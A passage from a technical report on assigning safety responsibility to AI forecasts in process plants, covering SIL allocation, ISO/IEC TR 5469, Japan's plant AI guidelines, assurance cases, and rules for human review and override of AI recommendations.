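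The limit should therefore be counted from the last physical inspection or repair, so that a new forecast can't extend it. A further delay should require new evidence about the machine, such as a handheld vibration reading or an oil sample containing no metal particles, because another forecast from the same model and sensor may repeat the original error. The plant should also recalculate the risk for the whole period up to the new date, at the load it plans to run, and confirm that the spare part and the backup machine will be available throughout.

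## How much safety responsibility may the AI be given?

A physical inspection, a spare part or a second compressor protects the plant even when the AI's forecast of equipment life is wrong. The more of these protections a plant keeps, the less its safety depends on the AI. Engineers in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, can calculate how much each protection must contribute and, by the same method, how much a plant relies on the forecast.

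### Dividing up the risk

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Under both, engineers estimate how often a hazard would lead to a dangerous event with no protection and how often the plant can tolerate that event, then divide the required reduction in frequency among the layers of protection. The share assigned to an automatic safety function determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

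Suppose a compressor bearing wears past its limit once every five years, and gas escapes each time unless something intervenes. The plant can tolerate one such escape in 10,000 years, so the layers of protection together must reduce the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A vibration trip that fails one time in a hundred provides a factor of 100, and inspections that miss one worn bearing in ten provide another factor of 10. The AI's life forecast must provide the remaining factor of 2 by catching half of the worn bearings that the inspectors miss.

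| Other protection in place | Factor left for the forecast | Equivalent grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trip and inspections | 2 | Below SIL 1 |
| Trip only | 20 | SIL 1 |
| Inspections only | 200 | SIL 2 |
| Neither | 2,000 | SIL 3 |

The model is the same in every row, but if managers cancel the inspections because the forecasts have been good, the requirement on the model becomes ten times stricter. It may then miss no more than one worn bearing in twenty. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch 59 consecutive worn bearings, which would take about 30 years at a plant where two bearings wear out each year.

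The multiplication is not valid if the forecast and the inspectors rely on the same vibration sensor, because they will then tend to miss the same bearings. The forecast may catch almost none of the bearings that the inspectors miss.

### Why learned models fit the standards poorly

IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, such as a relay that burns out, from systematic failures, which people build in through design mistakes. Software has only systematic failures, and their probability is hard to estimate. The standard therefore prescribes development and testing techniques for each SIL. Those techniques assume that engineers specify what a program must do, write code that does it, and test the code against the specification.

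Machine learning breaks this sequence because the training data take the place of a specification, as explained in the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). No document states how far a bearing's estimated life should fall when its vibration doubles at constant load, so no test can check whether the estimate falls by the right amount.

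Engineers also can't isolate one part of the model's behaviour. In ordinary software, they can add a safeguard against one hazard and test it separately. But if they add examples of sudden seizure to the model's training data, its estimates for slow wear may change too, so they have to retest everything.

Test coverage is also weaker evidence of safety for a neural network than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program has branches for different cases, and testers can check that they have tried every branch. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every reading, so a single test can run nearly all the code and reveal little about how the network will handle the next reading. If the model keeps learning in service, it will also no longer be the version that engineers tested.

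ISO and IEC note that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. These difficulties are much smaller for a simple model, such as a crack-growth model, because engineers can check its formula and constants. A plant that wants to give software more safety responsibility may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that its engineers can check.

### Usage levels in TR 5469

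ISO and IEC suggest classifying AI in two ways. The usage level describes how close the AI is to a safety function:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A network that trips the compressor |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make automatic decisions | Diagnosis of a faulty trip sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates trip logic |
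| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that cannot | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A bearing-life forecast |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | An isolated program for office energy reports |

The technology class describes how well engineers can verify the AI. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I, and extra methods can make them enough for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. At levels A1 to C, a Class II model must meet additional requirements, and TR 5469 gives no acceptable way to use a Class III model. A model may keep learning in service only at level D.

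The compressor adviser belongs at level C. The report's example of this level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a forecast that lets bearings run too long has that effect. The adviser does not qualify for level D, which requires the AI to have no effect on the safety function. A supplier might argue that it qualifies because the software cannot write to the controllers, but separating the networks does not stop an engineer from acting on bad advice.

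The scheme is less useful for a corroding pipe. It classifies AI by its relation to electronic safety systems, and no such system reacts to a pipe that thins at normal pressure. An AI whose wrong forecast was the main cause of a leak could still not clearly fit any of the levels.

ISO and IEC are turning the report, which only gives information, into TS 22440, a technical specification that sets requirements. BSI, the British standards body, records no change in scope. In *Artificial intelligence*, DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, as projects that began in February 2025. The comment period for a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a plant should check the status of all three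 parts before writing them into a contract.

### Japan's guidelines for plants

Japan has a procedure specifically for plants, set out in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The industry ministry, the labour ministry and the fire agency issued this second edition in March 2021 and planned to keep revising it, so a plant should check for a newer edition before relying on a particular rule. One plant owner had told them that, without a proper assessment of reliability, it would use AI only on unimportant equipment, some of which might not need maintenance anyway.

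The procedure covers harm from wrong outputs of one machine-learning component in one plant. It leaves hardware faults, cybersecurity and operating procedures to other methods. An ensemble, such as four networks combined by XGBoost, counts as one component because the ministries consider redundancy with several learned models too difficult to achieve at present.

The ministries distinguish three kinds of quality, following a general guideline from AIST, a national research institute. Quality in use is what people need from the whole system. For software that predicts the thickness of pipe walls, it includes not overlooking a pipe that an engineer should measure. External quality is what the model's output must achieve for this to happen, such as keeping dangerous errors within a limit. Internal quality concerns how the developer builds and maintains the model, and has eight parts:

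| Internal quality | Question for a pipe-thickness model |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Which pipes and which type of corrosion does it cover? |
| Coverage of problem cases | Has the team planned for risky combinations, such as salty air and a corrosive fluid? |
| Coverage of datasets | Is there enough data for each of these cases? |
| Uniformity of datasets | Does each case appear about as often as in real operation? |
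| Correctness of the model | Is it accurate on the test data? |
| Stability of the model | Does it give similar estimates for similar readings? |
| Reliability of the software | Do the training and prediction programs work properly? |
| Maintainability | How will the plant keep the model accurate as conditions change? |

Coverage and uniformity can conflict. A developer may need to add examples of rare, fast corrosion, which makes the data less like ordinary operation. The ministries ask developers to balance the two. Coverage of rare cases matters more for a model whose worst error could cause a leak.

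External quality covers risk avoidance and performance. Risk avoidance concerns errors that could injure people or cause serious losses, and is graded by AI safety level (AISL) as 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Performance concerns errors that waste time and money, and is graded from 0 to 2. The stricter requirement determines how much work the developer must do on internal quality. AISL 0.1 or performance grade 1 requires internal level 1, AISL 0.2 or performance grade 2 requires level 2, and AISL 1 requires level 3.

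### Severity and the chance to intervene

To set the AISL, a plant first decides whether it needs a SIL assessment of the whole safety system. It normally needs one if functional-safety standards apply to the equipment. It can skip the assessment and use a simpler method if a recognised hazard study has already confirmed that the plant is safe, or if independent safety systems of proven reliability would keep it safe whatever the model's output.

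The simpler method is a table that crosses the severity of the harm with people's ability to avoid it:

| Worst harm from a wrong output | Plant acts on the output directly | AI decides, a person confirms | AI informs, a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries; direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment |
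| Injury that needs treatment; direct damage of ¥10 million or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Scratches; direct damage below ¥10 million | Full SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| The same, but people at risk can easily avoid it | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

The plant uses the highest row that applies, based on either injuries or financial loss. The table is strict because it treats every harmful error as probable, regardless of how likely the harm is.

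A full SIL assessment can have three results. If the model needs no SIL, it gets AISL 0.2 in the cells that required the assessment. If it needs SIL 1, it gets AISL 1 and must also conform to IEC 61508, because AISL 1 alone does not qualify it for a SIL 1 function. If it needs SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to redesign the system. The ministries prohibit machine learning in such functions because of the high risk, citing the state of international discussions in March 2021.

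Statistics support the prohibition, because a model would have to catch 299 failures in a row to demonstrate SIL 2 with 95% confidence. In the compressor example, the plant therefore cannot replace the trip with the forecast, even if it keeps the inspections.

An independent checker can lower the AISL by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. It must run at all times, limit or overrule bad outputs, and have a design based on a SIL assessment. Software that rejects gas schedules likely to overfill a holder would qualify only if its developers had built it to that standard. A checker does not lower the AISL in a cell that calls for a full SIL assessment.

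An interlock, such as a level switch that automatically opens the flare, protects the plant whatever the model outputs, so it can reduce the severity of the harm. Suppose a wrong gas schedule could cause an injury that needs treatment, and operators confirm each schedule. The table then requires a full SIL assessment. If a proven interlock limits the worst outcome to scratches, the model needs AISL 0.2, and a qualifying checker reduces that to 0.1.

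### The pipe-thickness case

The ministries work through an example in which software estimates the current thickness of a pipe wall from the pipe's material and the contents, flow and pressure inside. An engineer uses the estimate and other data to decide whether to measure the pipe. The example has no checker to correct the estimate and no automatic system to prevent a leak.

Because the AI only informs the engineer, the last column of the table applies. The ministries leave each plant to judge the severity. If the worst leak could cause an injury that needs treatment, the model needs AISL 0.2, and its developer must meet the level 2 requirements for internal quality. If someone could die, the plant must carry out a full SIL assessment. A refinery could hardly rule out a death from a leak of hot, flammable oil like the one at Richmond, so the simpler route is mainly for less dangerous pipes.

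The direction of an error decides which side of external quality it belongs to. Suppose the minimum safe thickness is 6 mm and engineers measure any pipe with an estimate below 7 mm. If a wall is really 6.2 mm thick and the estimate is 7.1 mm, nobody measures it and it continues to thin. This is a safety error. If the wall is really 7.1 mm thick and the estimate is 6.2 mm, an engineer makes an unnecessary measurement and finds a sound pipe, which is only a performance error. (One sentence of the English text reverses the two, but the list of requirements is clear.)

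Both estimates are wrong by 0.9 mm, so they count equally in an average error. The plant needs a separate limit for each direction of error, and it should set the safety limit first. The ministries allow the highest performance grade where a plant badly needs to cut maintenance costs. A developer under pressure to eliminate needless measurements may adjust the model towards thicker estimates, which makes safety errors more likely.

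The data requirements also need care. In a related project by Yokogawa Electric, a supplier of control systems, the training data came from periodic measurements over two years at 20 locations on the piping above a distillation column. The ministries ask developers to check that their data cover the range of pipe materials. At Richmond, a model whose data listed the material only as "carbon steel" would have nominally met that request and still missed the low-silicon component that ruptured.

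### When nobody reviews a healthy result

The column can depend on what the software reports, as another of the ministries' cases shows. The software examines photographs of pipes and selects the pipes that need a visual inspection for corrosion. An engineer checks every image it selects, but nobody looks at the pipes it passes. The ministries therefore use the first column, where the plant acts on the output directly, even though the software controls nothing.

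The same reasoning applies to a compressor adviser that displays a message only when the estimated life falls below 60 days. If the model wrongly rates a bearing as healthy, no message appears and the compressor keeps running. In the first column, even damage of a few million yen would require a full SIL assessment. The last column is justified only if an engineer regularly reviews every forecast, including those that trigger no message.

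The ministries' closest case to the compressor is equipment deterioration. At a plant in a related project, vibration sensors on an agitator, which mixes the contents of a tank, gave several weeks' warning of a failure. Machine learning detected about four months ahead that the vibrations of the bearings and the reduction gear had stopped following their normal relationship. The plant used this earlier warning only to plan maintenance and order parts, while a separate system protected against failure. The ministries set no safety requirement for this kind of software, only requirements to diagnose deterioration correctly and early enough.

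This is reasonable if the forecast only adds an earlier warning, but not if the plant uses a good forecast to lengthen its inspection intervals, because it may then rely on the separate system to deal with more worn bearings. The ministries warn that their conclusion does not apply to every similar system.

### Equinor's barriers

In the Equinor framework, Ringstad and colleagues start from the accident. They use a bow-tie diagram with the dangerous event at its centre, the barriers that prevent it on the left and those that limit the harm on the right. Barriers consist of technical elements, such as a trip, and operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks people carry out.

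For the compressor, the central event is a gas escape. Inspections, timely replacement and the vibration trip are on the left, and gas detectors, isolation valves and evacuation are on the right. The life forecast can influence when the crew inspects the bearing, replaces it and tests the trip, although the forecast is not itself a barrier. Testing the model's accuracy does not measure any of these effects.

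Ringstad and colleagues then look for three kinds of problem. Technical problems include wrong predictions, drift and too little data from abnormal operation. Interaction problems include people trusting the AI too much, or so little that they ignore good advice. Organisational problems include unclear responsibilities, lost skills and no budget for maintaining the model. An accurate model can still become dangerous if the engineer who maintains it leaves and nobody takes over.

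Ringstad and colleagues' main criticism is that much risk assessment tests AI models in isolation, under laboratory-like conditions, and ignores the routines around them. For example, a model might catch 90% of failing bearings in a test, while an experienced technician catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, the two together would catch 98%, so using both would be better than replacing the technician's rounds with the model. The technician also notices oil leaks and loose bolts on equipment that has no model. Ringstad and colleagues therefore ask whether the right comparison is with the model alone, the person alone or both together.

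They also criticize frameworks so comprehensive that plants would struggle to comply. For example, the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, leads to a matrix with hundreds of entries.

The criticism applies only partly to Japan's guidelines. They start from how the whole system is used and take the surrounding protection into account, but their quality requirements cover only the model. They also set a lower required level when a person makes the decision, without requiring evidence that the person would notice an error. TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even add to it.

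The Equinor framework would reveal this weakness, but it has no levels or thresholds, and Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools are still needed. A plant can use the bow-tie to find everything the forecast influences and the Japanese table to decide how strict to be.

### An assurance case for the compressor adviser

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. TR 5469 suggests using one to set out the overall argument for accepting an AI. The Japanese ministries list three things a plant must show: that other systems and people limit what the plant demands of the model, that the developer follows suitable processes, and that the tests are sufficient.

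The following short case is for the compressor with both a trip and inspections. Its main claim is that a worn bearing will cause a gas escape no more than once in 10,000 years. It covers one compressor running at 90% to 110% of normal load. The adviser may bring a repair forward but may not postpone an inspection or a test of the trip.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Withdraw the adviser if |
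|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other protection works when the forecast is wrong | The trip has its own sensor and passes its tests; inspection dates are fixed | The trip acts before gas escapes | The trip is out of service, fails a test or is overdue for one |
| 2. The model catches at least half of the worn bearings that inspectors miss | Back-tests on other machines, shadow running and examination of removed bearings | Future bearings wear like past ones | A removed bearing is past its limit, but its last forecast was more than 30 days |
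| 3. The model runs only in tested conditions | Load records and a detector for unfamiliar readings | Staff report every relevant change | The load leaves the tested range, or the bearing type, lubricant or sensor changes |
| 4. Engineers respond in time | Dates of forecasts, reviews and repairs; delivery times for spares | Engineers also question healthy forecasts | Nobody reviews a forecast for a week |

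When any condition in the last column applies, the model goes back to shadow running and the crew ignores its forecasts until an engineer has resolved the problem. If the trip itself is out of service, the plant has lost a factor of 100 in protection and must also stop the compressor or provide an equivalent safeguard.

The evidence for claim 2 is the weakest. The model would have to catch five worn bearings in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than half of them. If its misses are unrelated to the inspectors' misses, any five worn bearings count, and a plant with two a year can collect them in two and a half years. If the plant can't assume this, it must count only the worn bearings that the inspectors missed. At an inspector miss rate of one in ten, collecting five would take 25 years.

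The plant may find it easier to improve the inspections. If they missed only one worn bearing in twenty, the trip and the inspections would meet the target without the forecast. The plant could then drop claim 2 and use the adviser only to save money, provided its advice did not weaken the trip or the inspections.

### Will it become paperwork?

An engineer might object that such a case will be filed and change nothing in the plant. Japan's guidelines show how this could happen. They include a template for recording the assessment, and a developer can satisfy an internal quality requirement by explaining why it does not apply. The ministries also tell suppliers that if they meet the listed requirements, they will not have to justify their methods to plant owners.

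The accuracy targets are a more serious weakness. The supplier and the plant may agree on them after trials have shown what the model can do, so they can choose targets that it already meets. A plant should derive the targets from the risk calculation, as in claim 2, and set them before the trials.

A correct document is useless if nobody is required to act on it, as with the repeated recommendations before the Richmond fire. Someone with the authority to switch off the adviser must therefore be responsible for the withdrawal conditions in the compressor case, and the software should apply those conditions automatically where it can.

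A plant can test the objection by checking whether the case changes its actions in events that would make the adviser dangerous. If the dispatch software raises the load to 120%, the forecast must be withdrawn under claim 3. If managers postpone a shutdown and the trip's test becomes overdue, the forecast must be withdrawn under claim 1.

None of the four conditions would detect in time that a vibration sensor reads 5% low, because the readings look normal and nobody has changed the sensor. A monthly check with a handheld instrument might also miss the error, since a 5% difference could come from the handheld instrument. In the earlier example, such a sensor made every forecast about a week too long, so the plant could subtract a week from each one.

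Someone who works for neither the supplier nor the production manager should choose the test events. At a small site, one engineer may have to write the safety case, review it and respond to the forecasts, so the review would not be independent. Such a site should use the adviser only as an extra warning and keep its existing inspections and replacement dates.

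## When must a person approve or override a recommendation, and do people catch its errors?

The assurance case for the compressor adviser relies on engineers reviewing every forecast, including forecasts of a healthy compressor, and responding in time. A person's approval prevents an accident only if that person notices a wrong recommendation and can reject it, yet plants often treat approval as the safeguard for any AI advice.

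### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's Cyber Security Centre and their partner agencies published voluntary guidance with four principles: understand AI, decide whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe measures. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents (software that can act on its own). The agencies say that people remain responsible for functional safety.

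The agencies suggest putting recommendations from a system that only advises through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge more caution when an AI acts on the controls, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI is changing control logic, they want certain triggers to require a person to intervene, such as a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state.

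The plant also needs to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies tell owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and to include steps for bypassing it in their safety and incident procedures. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial equipment, so contracts should specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over doing so.

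The firmest warning is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Because they can produce plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. A plant has to apply this rule to how people use a model's text as well as to formal decisions. For example, if a chatbot's summary of a compressor's maintenance records leaves out a note about metal particles in the oil, and an engineer keeps the compressor running because of that summary, the model has influenced a safety decision.

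The only risk stated in the guidance's generator-maintenance example is replacing equipment too early. The example's requirements include "reliable predictive failure detection," with no figure given, and rare false alarms, but no limit on missed failures. A team could meet the false-alarm requirement by making the model less sensitive, which would make it miss more failures. Elsewhere, the agencies warn that operators may overlook critical safety information if the AI misses it. A plant that copies the example should add failure in service as a risk and set a minimum detection rate.

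The agencies leave each plant to decide who may overrule the AI and how quickly. Sensible rules depend on how people respond to automated advice.

### Over-reliance, false alarms and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by leaving a noisy bearing in service because its forecast remaining life is 60 days. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

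People can fail to catch many of an automated aid's errors. In a laboratory experiment described in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice almost every time. They performed worse than people who had no aid.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. In a plant, a person may be able to accept a forecast with one click but have to walk to the compressor with a handheld instrument to check it.

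Such results may exaggerate the problem among experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no evidence all used experts on realistic tasks. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

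A plant engineer may review good forecasts for months before seeing a bad one. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using a formal model and a field experiment with 181 recruiters, that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a person and a better AI together can do worse than the same person with a weaker one.

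The opposite problem is disuse, or ignoring good advice, often because of earlier false alarms. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, note that maintenance decision-makers often refuse to use data-driven advice. Smart Industry's *If AI isn't the problem, what is?* describes a plant whose operators abandoned an expensive maintenance tool within weeks because they could not see where its recommendations came from. The same article describes a technician who was right to ignore a critical alert. These are anecdotes, but they show why a plant should not treat every rejection as a mistake.

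People may also lack the feedback they need to judge the AI. *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) reports research from the business school ESMT Berlin showing that people's work setting can prevent them from learning whether the machine decides better than they do. For example, a crew that replaces a bearing early never sees when it would have failed. Opening the removed bearing therefore helps train the crew as well as validate the model.

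Relying on AI can also weaken people's skills, which is harder to notice. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* also cites a study in which students did better while practising with AI, but 17% worse than their peers in an exam without it. Engineers who already know their job differ from students, but CISA warns of a similar loss of manual skills in plants, where staff would need those skills most when the AI fails.

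### Experiments in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiment on plant operation used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. They split the participants into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI advice. The AI detected faults early, explained the possible consequences and gave a shortened procedure suited to the situation.

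Each participant dealt with three faults. The table compares the group with AI advice with the group that had everything except the AI:

| Fault | Flood of alarms? | Significant effects of adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller fails | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | No | The same, plus more accurate settings and less serious consequences |
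| Reactor cooling fails | Yes | Participants acknowledged more alarms |

The AI clearly helped with the two simpler faults but hardly at all in the hardest case, where filtering the alarms had already reduced the error rate significantly compared with ordinary alarms. A plant with frequent alarm floods may therefore gain more from fixing its alarm system than from buying an AI adviser. However, the last two groups had only 21 people each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

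Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants with and without the AI on the same simulator. Those with the AI reacted faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload. But they had lower situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant) and scored lower on stabilising the whole system. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the procedure. The abstract reports increased situational awareness, which does not match this comparison. The two studies come from the same project and may share participants, so they do not independently confirm each other.

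Neither study tested whether operators catch bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested control values as optimal and counted departures from them as human error. The experiments are reasonable evidence that good advice speeds up an operator's response, but not that an operator will reject a dangerous recommendation.

### Does adding a person improve the decision?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

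| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person alone is better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone is better than the person | −0.54 |

In one of the experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

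An engineer who sees only the model's data, and interprets it less well than the model, may therefore make the forecasts worse. This is a reason to give the engineer different information, such as an oil sample, but a weak reason to remove the engineer, because these experiments mostly measured average performance and a plant needs protection against rare, very costly errors. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence did not significantly change the results, so showing an engineer a prediction interval may achieve little unless a rule requires action when the interval's lower bound reaches a limit.

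The best field evidence on maintenance comes from a study of truck repairs, *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024), which followed several hundred technicians before and after their company introduced an AI that predicted engine breakdowns. Technicians made a repair in only 36.6% of the truck-weeks with a high-severity alert, compared with 10.5% of all truck-weeks. Ignoring many of the alerts was probably sensible, because the published rates imply that only about one in seven came with a breakdown, although prompt repairs may have prevented other breakdowns.

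Harris and Yellen estimate that the AI saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of what better repair decisions could have saved. They had to calculate the savings with a model because repair costs rose over the same period. The savings came from avoiding unnecessary repairs, and the frequency of breakdowns did not change significantly.

This is strong evidence that experts don't simply obey or ignore AI. But it is a poor reason to relax inspections of a gas compressor, because only 21.4% of breakdowns had a high-severity alert. The weekly chance of a breakdown was about 1.7% overall and about 1.4% without such an alert, so the absence of an alert was only slightly reassuring.

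### What a useful check requires

A reviewer needs enough time to check each recommendation. Suppose the steelworks gas tool issues a new schedule every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. Spending three minutes on each would take nearly five hours of the shift. If one schedule in 500 is dangerous, the operator would see a dangerous one about every five shifts, after approving hundreds of good ones. The plant should ask for approval only when a schedule changes something important, so that the operator has time to examine it.

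The reviewer also needs independent information. If a vibration sensor has come loose and reads low, its trend chart will agree with the forecast because both use the same readings. Walker and colleagues base their "trust but verify" approach on the practice of nuclear plant staff, who do not rely on a single source of data for a decision. Yet people they surveyed at an industry conference would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation that came with enough information, even if they didn't understand the algorithm. More charts from the same sensor could make people more comfortable without making an error easier to see.

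A plant can have engineers write down their own repair date before they see the forecast. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first reduces over-reliance, and explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to verify. For a bearing, the software could identify the suspected faulty part and show where to check it with a handheld reading. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that people prefer designs that don't make them decide first, so a plant might reserve this step for repair postponements and a random sample of forecasts that show healthy equipment.

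Competence is harder to maintain as experienced staff leave. Schneider Electric's Ahmed Wafi told the conference that POWER covered that about 40% of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade. Their replacements may never have diagnosed a failing bearing without software. They can practise by regularly assessing machines from raw readings, then comparing their judgement with the workshop's findings.

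Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to override a recommendation without being punished for it. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports research finding that employers often penalise people for overriding AI, even when the person's decision was better. An operator who expects to have to explain every lost hour of production has a strong reason to accept the recommendation. Managers should therefore promise not to punish cautious overrides made in good faith, and keep that promise even when an override proves unnecessary.

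A plant can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing known bad recommendations with good ones, in a simulator or on old records, and counting how many of the bad ones they reject. Reviewers would have to catch 29 bad recommendations in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how many errors they catch in normal work.

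Even if an operator does well in tests, the plant can count that person as a safeguard only once. Suppose the operator who approves a gas schedule also responds to the high-level alarm, and has a one in ten chance of failing at each task. The plant can't multiply these to get a one in a hundred chance of failing at both, because the same tiredness or mistaken belief could cause both failures. Before a plant claims a lower grade from Japan's severity table because a person makes the decision, it should test its reviewers with planted errors.

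### Who may overrule the AI?

The rules for approving or overriding a recommendation should be stricter for decisions that reduce the safety margin than for those that increase it. Suppose the AI predicts that a bearing will fail before the next shutdown, the engineer disagrees, and each is equally likely to be right. If a planned repair costs 1 and a failure costs 10, repairing now costs 1 and waiting costs 5.5 on average, because the bearing is equally likely to fail or to last until a planned repair.

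The need for a second approval should depend more on whether a decision reduces the safety margin than on whether the person agrees with the AI. Accepting advice to postpone an inspection and rejecting advice to repair urgently both reduce the margin, so both should need a second approval. A rule that covered only disagreements would miss cases where a person accepts the AI's wrong advice that equipment is safe.

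These rules would suit the compressor and the gasholder:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence needed | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair earlier than the AI advises | Maintenance engineer alone | A reason, recorded afterwards | The existing date stands |
| Postpone a repair the AI calls urgent | Maintenance engineer and a second engineer who does not report to production | A new physical check and the risk up to the new date | The repair goes ahead or the compressor stops |
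| Accept a later date than the current plan | The same two people | A documented risk assessment | The existing date stands |
| Leave more room in the gasholder than the AI advises | Gas operator alone | A log entry | The fallback schedule applies |
| Use part of the gasholder's reserve | Gas operator and shift supervisor | A second level reading and a working flare | The fallback schedule applies |

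Nobody may use these rules to exceed a fixed inspection limit or disable the safety instrumented system. The plant also has to assign the roles by name, because companies differ in who makes these decisions. PrimaVera (2025), a research project on predictive maintenance, describes one company where only planners make them and another where technicians can too.

Making caution easy raises two serious objections. First, staff may replace so many parts early that the AI saves nothing. The plant can deal with this by reviewing cautious overrides as a group each month instead of requiring permission for each one. Second, an action that looks cautious can create a different hazard. Stopping one compressor may overload the other, and reducing a boiler's gas use may overfill the gasholder. Repairs carry risks too, as the explosion during maintenance at Clairton showed. Engineers should therefore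 agree beforehand which cautious actions one person may take alone on each machine, and what to check first.

### Deadlines and silence

The time available for a decision is the time until the limit minus the time the response takes to work. An engineer has eight days to decide if the lower bound on a bearing's life is 30 days, a spare takes 20 days to arrive and the repair takes two days. A reminder should go to a deputy well before the eighth day.

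The same calculation shows when an operator has too little time to approve a recommendation. In the earlier example of a furnace that stops suddenly, the gasholder reaches its limit in about 22 minutes. If the boiler takes 20 minutes to respond, the operator has about two minutes to read the advice, check it and act. The flare therefore has to open without waiting for approval.

Advice should also expire. A bearing forecast could expire after a week at most, or sooner if the load leaves the assumed range, a sensor fails a check or a crew works on the machine. A gas schedule could expire after half an hour, or as soon as the measured level differs from the forecast by a third of the reserve. The software should then remove the advice from the screen, since it would still look as convincing as current advice.

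Silence should never count as approval to reduce the margin. If nobody responds to an urgent bearing forecast, the purchasing system can order the spare on the eighth day, since ordering too early costs less than ordering too late. The repair date must not change just because the planner is absent. If nobody responds to a recommendation for the gasholder, the plant returns to its fallback schedule.

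CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any user's. The plant should also log the person's decision, the reason for it and the eventual outcome. Without the outcome, the plant can't tell whether a high acceptance rate is due to good advice or to nobody checking it.

### One control loop at a time

Under Wafi's one-loop-at-a-time approach, a plant automates the next loop once its staff are confident enough in the system. ABB's Cody Falcon told the same conference that trust is the main barrier to autonomous operation and a fully autonomous facility is at least five years away. But trust is a poor test of readiness because it can grow during months in which nothing difficult happens. Each step should depend on the system achieving results that the plant specified in advance.

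For a valve that mixes gas at the steelworks, the steps could be:

| Stage | What the AI does | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Calculates settings that nobody uses | Forecast errors stay within the reserve during start-ups, part load and furnace stops | Not applicable |
| Advice | Recommends a setting for the operator to enter | Operators catch planted errors and can run the fallback | Reviews lapse or forecasts get worse |
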